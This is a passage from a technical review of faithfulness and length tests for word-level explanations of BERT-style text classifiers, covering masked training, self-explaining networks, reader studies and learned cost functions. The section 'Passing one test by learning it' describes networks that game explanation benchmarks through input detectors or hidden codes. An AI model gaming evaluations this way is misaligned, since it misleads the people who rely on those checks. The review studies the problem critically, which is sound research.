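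The remedy is to include masked texts in the network's training. Each training text gets a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

Training on masked texts also changed how good the explanations looked. Hase and colleagues searched for the words that best preserved the network's confidence, keeping 5% to 50% of the text. On SNLI, with a random search of 1,000 runs, the ordinary networks were on average 1.5 points more confident with the chosen words than with the full text, while the networks trained on masked texts were 15.4 points less confident. On film reviews short enough to test every subset, the ordinary networks gained 0.9 points and those trained on masked texts lost 2.7, a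 difference that an imperfect search can't have caused. On the other four datasets, the change was less than five points, and on one of them the explanations improved.

So for SNLI at least, many short explanations of the ordinary networks seem to have passed the test because the networks reacted oddly to blanks. But the experiments don't measure how much an explanation changes from one random start to another, which is what the argument is about. Training on masked texts also produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision an existing network has already made.

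### The counting example

Training on blanks doesn't solve every problem with the masking test. Hase and colleagues discuss an example by De Cao and colleagues, in which a network decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. If we mask everything except a single 8, the answer is still "more 8s", so one 8 is a sufficient explanation. De Cao and colleagues object that the network counted all the 8s and 1s to reach its decision, and that a digit isn't irrelevant just because we can drop it.

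Hase and colleagues answer that the search did what it was designed to do. If we want to know which digits the network used, we should define what counts as using a digit and search for that instead.

The single 8 is enough only because a blank can't be a 1. If the left-out digits could take any value, an explanation for a ten-digit sequence would need at least six digits, since the rest might all be 1s. The explanation in the example is short because the test replaces the other digits with blanks, even if the network handles blanks perfectly.

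### Checking that masked texts are familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that the initial training of BERT and similar models usually masks only 12% or 15% of a text, and that the network may lose its ability to interpret the blank during later training. They leave half of the texts in each training batch intact and mask words at random in the other half, at rates from 0% to 100%.

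Madsen and colleagues also check the result with a statistical test, which compares the network's internal values for a text masked according to an explanation with those for randomly masked texts. A clear difference makes the explanation suspect. They acknowledge that a masked text that passes may still be unusual in some way the test can't detect.

This difference can arise because explanations aren't random selections of words. Hase and colleagues note that a perfect match would require training on the explanations themselves, which could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the network if each one had to be found by search.

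### Training a network to explain itself

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the network to produce the explanation itself, a method they call *sufficient subset training*. In addition to its usual output, which gives the class, the network has a second output that gives each word a number between 0 and 1. The words with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation.

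During training, each text goes through the network twice. The first pass gives a prediction and an explanation, and the second pass uses the text with every word outside the explanation masked. Training then tries to reduce the sum of three losses:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The *prediction loss* is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The *faithfulness loss* is a similar penalty on the second pass, but its target is the class that the network predicted on the first pass, so a wrong prediction should get an explanation too. The *size loss* is the sum of the second output's numbers.

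Suppose the second output for "not a bad film" is 0.9 for *not*, 0.2 for *a*, 0.7 for *bad* and 0.4 for *film*. The explanation is {not, bad} and the size loss is 2.2. If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the full review and 0.6 for the masked one, the other two losses are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Training would push the network to give "positive" a higher probability for the masked review and to lower the second output for all four words.

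Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and adjust only ξ, the weight on size. Raising ξ gives shorter explanations that pass less often. Their size loss counts every word equally, but it would be easy to multiply each word's number by a weight chosen by the user, so that including some words was penalised more than including others.

The user can also choose a second pass that replaces the left-out words with random ones, or one that uses an adversarial attack to look for the most damaging small changes to them. Bassan and colleagues tried the attack version only on images. Even on images, surviving the attack doesn't prove that an explanation is robust.

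### Results for BERT

Bassan and colleagues trained BERT in this way on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI. They compared its explanations with those that Anchors and backward selection found for ordinary BERT classifiers, using the MASK token for the test:

| Method | IMDB: text kept | Passes | Time | SNLI: text kept | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 22.4 s | 10% | 40.24% | 94.8 s |
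| Sufficient input subsets | 22.57% | 97.89% | 14.9 s | 12.74% | 49.29% | 23.1 s |
| Sufficient subset training | 28.96% | 98.05% | about 0.001 s | 39% | 95.88% | about 0.001 s |

On IMDB, the trained network has no real advantage in quality, because sufficient input subsets are shorter and pass the test almost exactly as often. On SNLI, the network's explanations pass about twice as often but are three times as long.

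The 49.29% figure is odd because backward selection doesn't stop until its result passes a masking test. It probably used a different test, with another blank or with a threshold too low to guarantee that the model predicts the same class out of SNLI's three. If so, the low figure shows how much the result depends on the choice of blank, not that the search failed.

The comparison also favours the trained network because, unlike the ordinary classifiers, it was trained on masked texts. Running backward selection on the trained network would show whether its own explanations are better than the ones a search can find.

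The speed is a clear advantage. Training on IMDB took about 9,700 seconds instead of 5,000, but at 14.9 seconds per explanation, the extra time is made up after about 320 reviews. Accuracy fell by 0.89% on IMDB and 0.32% on SNLI.

The pass rates were measured over many texts, so they don't guarantee that any one explanation passes. But with one more run per text, a user could catch the 2% of IMDB explanations that fail and use backward selection for those texts.

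With random replacement words instead of blanks, the trained networks' explanations passed about 95% of the time on both datasets, but they kept 49.7% of the text on IMDB and 53.69% on SNLI. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues observed that explanations stay at about half the input when ξ is close to zero, because the second output starts out random and hardly changes. The explanations here are also close to half the text, and ξ was ten times smaller than for masking, so the size loss may have had very little effect.

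Anchors does surprisingly well on this test for IMDB. Its explanations used only 1.12% of the text and passed 89.1% of the time. Many users would surely accept a few more failures for an explanation less than a fortieth as long.

### Passing one test by learning it

A network trained on a test may learn to pass it without its explanations becoming more informative. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) constructs an extreme example by adding a detector to an ordinary classifier. The detector recognises whether the input is a full text or only the words of an explanation. Full texts go to the classifier as before. For an explanation, the program assigns complete confidence to the class that the detector associates with it.

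The predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same, but the scores improved. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, average confidence in the original class rose by 0.20 when only the explanation remained. On film reviews, even randomly chosen words then scored better than LIME's words had with the original classifier.

In sufficient subset training, the same network chooses the words and later classifies the masked text, so it could learn a code that signals the class through its choice of words. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a program that selects a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. The selected mark is enough to recover the class, but it doesn't help the reader understand the prediction. Testing the selected words on a separate network trained on randomly masked texts doesn't reliably detect such codes. Hsia and colleagues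 found two simple ones that got the best possible scores on a benchmark of this kind.

One check is to test explanations in a way that the network wasn't trained for. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the blanks with random words, explanations from the networks trained on masking passed only 75.7% of the time on IMDB, down from 98.05%. On SNLI, the rate fell from 95.88% to 44.81%, not far above the one in three expected from guessing among three classes. So more than half of the SNLI explanations were enough to keep the prediction only while the other words stayed blank. This doesn't prove that the networks had learned a code, because random words are a harder test.

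## What readers need: tests of explanation length and other costs

Minimising length is only worthwhile if shorter explanations are better for readers. La Malfa and colleagues assumed that people find shorter explanations easier to interpret, but didn't test this. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption using LimitedInk, a network that selects explanations of whatever length the user asks for.

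### Choosing the length in advance

LimitedInk has two parts, both based on BERT. The first selects words, and the second predicts the class from those words alone. LimitedInk is trained to predict the correct class, not to match the prediction of a network given the full text, so it can't explain an existing classifier.

The selector gives each word i a mask value mᵢ between 0 (left out) and 1 (kept). To keep k of the n words, it makes k random draws that favour words that seem important in context, and each word gets the highest value it received in any draw. The draws give values close to 0 or 1 instead of exact ones, so that training can adjust the selector gradually. Two draws can land on the same word, which would leave the explanation too short, so the training objective also controls the length:

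loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × scatter + λ₂ × length error

The prediction loss is the same penalty as in sufficient subset training, but applied to the selected words alone. The *scatter* is the sum of the differences |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| between the mask values of neighbouring words, which is small when the kept words are next to each other. The *length error* is the sum of the distances between the mask values, sorted from lowest to highest, and a list of n − k zeros followed by k ones.

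Suppose k is 2 and the mask for "not a bad film" is 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4. The sorted values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1, 1, so the length error is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. Any mask with two ones and two zeros has a length error of 0, but its scatter depends on which words it keeps. The scatter is 3 for {not, bad}, 2 for {not, film} and 1 for {not, a}, so the network selects {not, bad} only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the higher scatter.

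Shen and colleagues trained five networks for each dataset, one each to keep 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words. On film reviews, the best of them had a classification F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a network that read the full text and 0.84 for an earlier self-explaining method. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right.

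### The reader study

Shen and colleagues then chose 100 film reviews at random from those that the networks had classified correctly. They prepared ten versions of each review. Five showed the words LimitedInk had selected, one version for each of the five lengths, and the other five showed random words. Each random version had the same number of words as the matching LimitedInk version and about as many separate stretches of text, so readers couldn't do better with LimitedInk's words just because those words formed longer phrases. The researchers replaced the hidden words with strings of dots of random length to conceal the review's length.

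Crowd workers guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each assignment contained five different reviews, one at each length. To keep workers from piecing a review together from two versions, Shen and colleagues divided 200 workers into ten groups and gave each group only one version of any review. In the end, 110 workers took part and completed 1,169 of the 1,400 assignments.

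With 10% of the words, readers guessed correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's selection and 63% of the time from random words. They were no more confident with LimitedInk's words either. At greater lengths, the selected words were more useful than random ones, as readers' F1 scores show:

| Words shown | Negative reviews, LimitedInk | Negative, random | Positive reviews, LimitedInk | Positive, random |
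|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that readers' gains level off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier work on these reviews kept 10% to 30%. Scores clearly levelled off for negative reviews, but were still rising at 50% for positive ones.

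The study doesn't show that LimitedInk's shortest explanations were worse than random words. There were only about 585 guesses per method at each length, so a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Shen and colleagues do report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares which labels readers chose, coded as 1 for positive and 2 for negative, not how often readers were right. The coding is also unclear, because values of only 1 and 2 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, yet the one reported for LimitedInk is 0.71. Readers could also answer that the text was empty, and the calculation may include those answers as a third number.

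### How far the result applies

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and one way of selecting words. The second limitation may matter a lot, because the words LimitedInk selected often differed from those people had marked as evidence in the same texts. On film reviews, its best network kept half the words and half of the marked words, as we would expect from random selection. On three of the other four datasets, it kept a smaller share of the marked words than of the text as a whole. Some marked words may have been past BERT's input limit, which would lower these figures. Still, readers may have struggled at 10% partly because LimitedInk selected the wrong words, and a better method might do well at the same length.

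Percentages are also hard to apply to texts of other lengths. Some of these reviews exceed BERT's limit of about 510 tokens, so 10% of a review can be 50 words or more, while {not, bad} is already half of "not a bad film". The study therefore doesn't show how many words a reader needs to understand the classification of a tweet.

The study measured understanding only by whether readers could guess the label. The network had classified every review correctly, so a reader could guess every label by working out what the reviewer thought, without learning anything about the network. Misclassified reviews would make a better test, since a good explanation of a mistake should lead readers to guess the *wrong* sentiment.

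Nobody seems to have repeated the study with other texts or other ways of selecting words. Feng and colleagues' earlier experiments had similar results, with people doing badly on questions cut down to two or three words. More recent work often measures *simulatability*, which is how well someone can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) varies the number of features in an explanation from one to three and measures the effect on guesses about a model's answers. It also gives an example of an explanation doing harm, in which the correct guess, "El Temür", changed to no answer after the model's written reasoning was added.

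Using language models instead of human readers would make such studies much cheaper, but it may not measure the same thing. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that when the class names were visible, explanations made little difference to how well language models guessed a classifier's output. The paper examines whether the models rely mainly on what they already know about the task. Human readers of film reviews can also rely on prior knowledge, so the random-word control in the LimitedInk study is useful.

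### Charging for scattered words

If readers find unbroken phrases easier to follow, the cost function should penalise gaps. However, La Malfa and colleagues' definition requires the total cost to be a sum of the costs of individual words, which rules out such a penalty.

Suppose each word of "not a bad film" costs 1, and each unbroken run of kept words costs another 2. The seven robust explanations then cost:

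| Words kept | Number of words | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, a, bad | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| a, bad, film | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| not, bad | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| not, film | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| not, a, bad, film | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| not, a, film | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| not, bad, film | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Adding *a* to {not, bad} lowers the cost from 6 to 5 because it joins two runs into one, but adding *a* to the empty explanation raises the cost from 0 to 3. If the cost were a sum of fixed word weights, *a* would add the same amount in both cases, so no set of weights can reproduce this table.

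The lowest-cost explanation can now be reducible. For example, {not, a, bad} would still be robust without *a*, but removing *a* would increase its cost. Deleting words one at a time can therefore increase the cost, even if the explanation stays robust after every deletion.

The hitting set algorithm needs a different first step because its usual MaxSAT encoding has one optional constraint per word, which covers only the cost of that word. Unchanged, the algorithm would ignore the cost of runs and could return {not, bad}, which has a cost of 6.

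The rest of the algorithm can stay the same. In *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023) use a similar loop to explain the solutions of logic puzzles. They prove that it works for any cost a computer can calculate, even one that falls when the explanation grows. The proof requires only that each proposal is a hitting set with the lowest actual cost. In practice, the hitting set solver limits which costs can be used.

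Gamba and colleagues use *integer programming*, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole-number variables. Their own costs are weighted sums, but we can add the charge for runs with one extra variable per word. Let dᵢ be 1 if the explanation keeps word i and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 1 if a run starts there. The program is then:

- minimise the sum of all dᵢ plus 2 times the sum of all sᵢ
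- for every word, require sᵢ ≥ dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁, counting d₀ as 0
- for every list of words changed by a counterexample, require the dᵢ of its words to add up to at least 1

The second line forces sᵢ to be 1 whenever the explanation keeps a word but not the one before it. With this program as its first step, the algorithm can run as follows:

| Proposal | Cost | Largest drop from the other words | Words changed by the counterexample |
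|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 10 | not, a |
| not | 3 | 6 | bad, film |
| a, bad | 4 | 6 | not, film |
| not, a, bad | 5 | 2 | no counterexample |

The solver must also consider hitting sets that contain unnecessary words. After the third counterexample, the irreducible hitting sets are {not, bad}, {not, film} and {a, film}, and each costs 6. A solver that considered only these would miss the two explanations that cost 5.

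Branch and bound needs a larger change, because it searches for the highest-cost words that can be freed and assumes that freeing a word always reduces the total by that word's cost. When each run of kept words adds its own cost, freeing *a* can increase the total. The search would have to calculate the full cost of each explanation it reaches, and abandon a branch only when a lower bound on that cost is already too high. One safe bound is the cost of the words already kept in that branch plus the cost of one run.

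More complex costs may slow the search for hitting sets, which took about 90% of the running time in preliminary tests of Gamba and colleagues' program. For neural networks, the verifier probably takes a much larger share of the time, so a slower search for hitting sets may not matter much.

Their method also accepts conditions on the explanation, so a user could require exactly k words, as in LimitedInk, and still get a proof of robustness. If the shortest robust explanation has at most k words and the text has at least k, then a robust explanation of length k exists, because adding words to a robust explanation keeps it robust. The extra words could fill gaps between the necessary ones.

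### Where should the prices come from?

In abduction, the cost of a hypothesis originally measured how unlikely it was. *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization* (Perri, Scarcello and Leone, 2003) gives the example of a computer that can't reach another one on its network. Five sets of offline machines would explain this. If each offline machine has a cost of 1, the best explanation is the one with only two, since many machines are unlikely to be offline at once. In text classification, every word in an explanation is certain to be in the text, so the costs have to reflect what the reader wants instead.

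Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2022), in *On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests*, describe four ways to represent a reader's preferences:

- a list of features that explanations may use, which could leave out technical terms or things that the person can't change, such as age
- a logical condition that every explanation must satisfy
- a ranking of features into groups, where avoiding an unwanted feature in one group takes priority over anything in later groups
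- a weight for each feature, where the best explanation has the lowest total

With weights, one feature with a large weight can be worth including if it replaces many features with small weights. The ranking doesn't allow this trade-off, and neither does a fixed deletion order.

Audemard and colleagues tested the weights on random forests, which classify by a majority vote of many decision trees. They had no data on real preferences, so they took weights from three substitutes: SHAP scores, the importance of each feature to the forest, and how common the words in a feature's name are. On heart disease data, an input had an average of 42 shortest explanations, but only 1.3 or 1.4 with the lowest total weight, whichever set of weights was used.

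Like Falconmore, they count this as a benefit. But almost any unequal weights, even random ones, would have this effect because they make exact ties rare. Having few minimum-cost explanations doesn't show that readers would prefer those explanations.

Audemard and colleagues also make a mistake in preparing the weights. Their substitutes can give negative weights, so they add the same amount to every feature's weight to make them all positive. Contrary to what they state, this can change which explanations have the lowest total weight, because a longer explanation receives the added amount more times. If every feature had a weight of −6, a two-feature explanation would total −12 and a one-feature explanation −6, so the longer one would have the lower total. Adding 7 to each weight would change the totals to 2 and 1, so the shorter one would have the lower total.

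Word frequency would also be a questionable guide for text. In "not a bad film", *a* would have the lowest cost because everyone knows it, but it gives the reader no information about the film.

PyXAI's *Preferences* page describes software that lets users give each feature a weight or exclude it. Because a single set of weights may not suit everyone, Bounia et al. (2023) study how to find a diverse set of preferred explanations for decision trees.

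### Learning prices from readers' choices

Few users could say how much more heavily to penalise a name than an adjective, but they may be able to say which of two explanations they prefer. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) learn the penalty weights from such choices. An explanation of one Sudoku step consists of filled-in cells and rules (each digit appears once in a row, column or block) that together force the value of another cell.

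Foschini and colleagues show two explanations for the same cell. One uses four filled-in cells and three rules, and the other uses eight cells and one rule. The first is smaller, with seven items instead of nine, but they consider the second easier to understand, presumably because the reader has to apply only one rule.

The method starts with equal weights. The user picks the better of two explanations, and the weight for each category then changes in proportion to its count in the rejected explanation minus its count in the chosen one. Suppose cells and rules both have a weight of 1, and the user prefers an explanation with eight cells and one rule to one with four cells and three rules. With a step size of 0.2, the weight for cells falls by 0.8 to 0.2, and the weight for rules rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The cost of the preferred explanation falls from 9 to 3, and the cost of the other falls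 from 7 to 5. The real system uses more categories and rescales them so that those with large counts don't dominate.

The Choice Perceptron, an existing version of this method, often offered pairs in which one explanation was at least as good as the other in every respect, so the user's answer provided no new information. Foschini and colleagues' version, MACHOP, requires each explanation to be better than the other in some respect. It also favours pairs that differ in ways that seem important to the user or that it hasn't yet explored.

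Thirty people used both versions. After 10, 30 and 50 choices, they compared explanations based on the learned weights with the smallest explanations, for 56 steps of a new puzzle. They could also say they had no preference.

| Choices made | Preferred MACHOP | Preferred smallest | Preferred Choice Perceptron | Preferred smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
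| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

People clearly preferred MACHOP's explanations to the smallest ones after it had learned from 30 choices, but preferred the smallest when it had learned from only ten. Poorly estimated costs can therefore be worse than equal ones. The study measured only which explanation people liked, not whether they understood it better, and people may like explanations that don't help them.

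For text, the categories could include names, function words, sentiment words and the number of separate runs of words. The user would then set a weight for each category instead of for every word in the dictionary, and these weights could apply to new texts. None of these studies tested this on text.

### Matching the words that people mark

We can also learn about readers from the passages that people mark as evidence when they classify a text themselves. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) trains a transformer to select words in a way that resembles these markings, which usually cover whole phrases.

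Their network predicts a class from the full text and also gives every word a mask value for each class. Training rewards masks whose selected words are enough to predict the correct class and whose remaining words are not. The classifier learns only from full texts, so unlike LimitedInk, it can't come to depend on its own selections. Its accuracy was about the same as an ordinary classifier's.

To get unbroken phrases, Brinner and Zarrieß let each word raise or lower the mask values of its neighbours. The network gives word i a strength wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and its influence on a word d places away is wᵢ × exp(−d²/σᵢ). Training pushes the widths towards 3, at which the next word gets 72% of the strength, the second 26%, and the third 5%. A more common approach, which LimitedInk uses, is to penalise changes between neighbouring words. Brinner and Zarrieß found this penalty ineffective in other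 methods, which soon selected every word or none as it was strengthened.

They measured agreement with human markings on film reviews and on abstracts of papers about invasive species. For each text, they selected as many words as people had marked. The word score is the F1 score for individual words, and the phrase score measures how well whole phrases overlap:

| Method | Reviews: words | Reviews: phrases | Abstracts: words | Abstracts: phrases |
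|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.222 | 0.003 |
| LIME | 0.369 | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.007 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.544 | 0.195 | 0.416 | 0.194 |
| Trained on human markings | 0.626 | 0.169 | 0.509 | 0.257 |

Their method came fairly close to a network trained directly on the markings. It did better than that network on phrases in film reviews, which they attribute to the test reviews having more extensive markings than the training reviews. They describe their method as having no explicit supervision, but it had some indirect help, because they used agreement with human markings to choose which version of the network to keep.

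An explanation that agrees closely with human judgement looks sensible but may not be true of the classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that the overlap may be low when the network reaches its predictions differently from people. A method rewarded for agreement would then hide this difference, which users need to know about.

Human markings would be safer as a way to set word costs in a search for robust explanations. Marked words could have a much lower cost than unmarked ones, so that the search would return a natural-looking explanation if a robust one existed. If the lowest-cost explanation still contained unmarked words, the user would know that the marked words alone weren't enough to fix the prediction.
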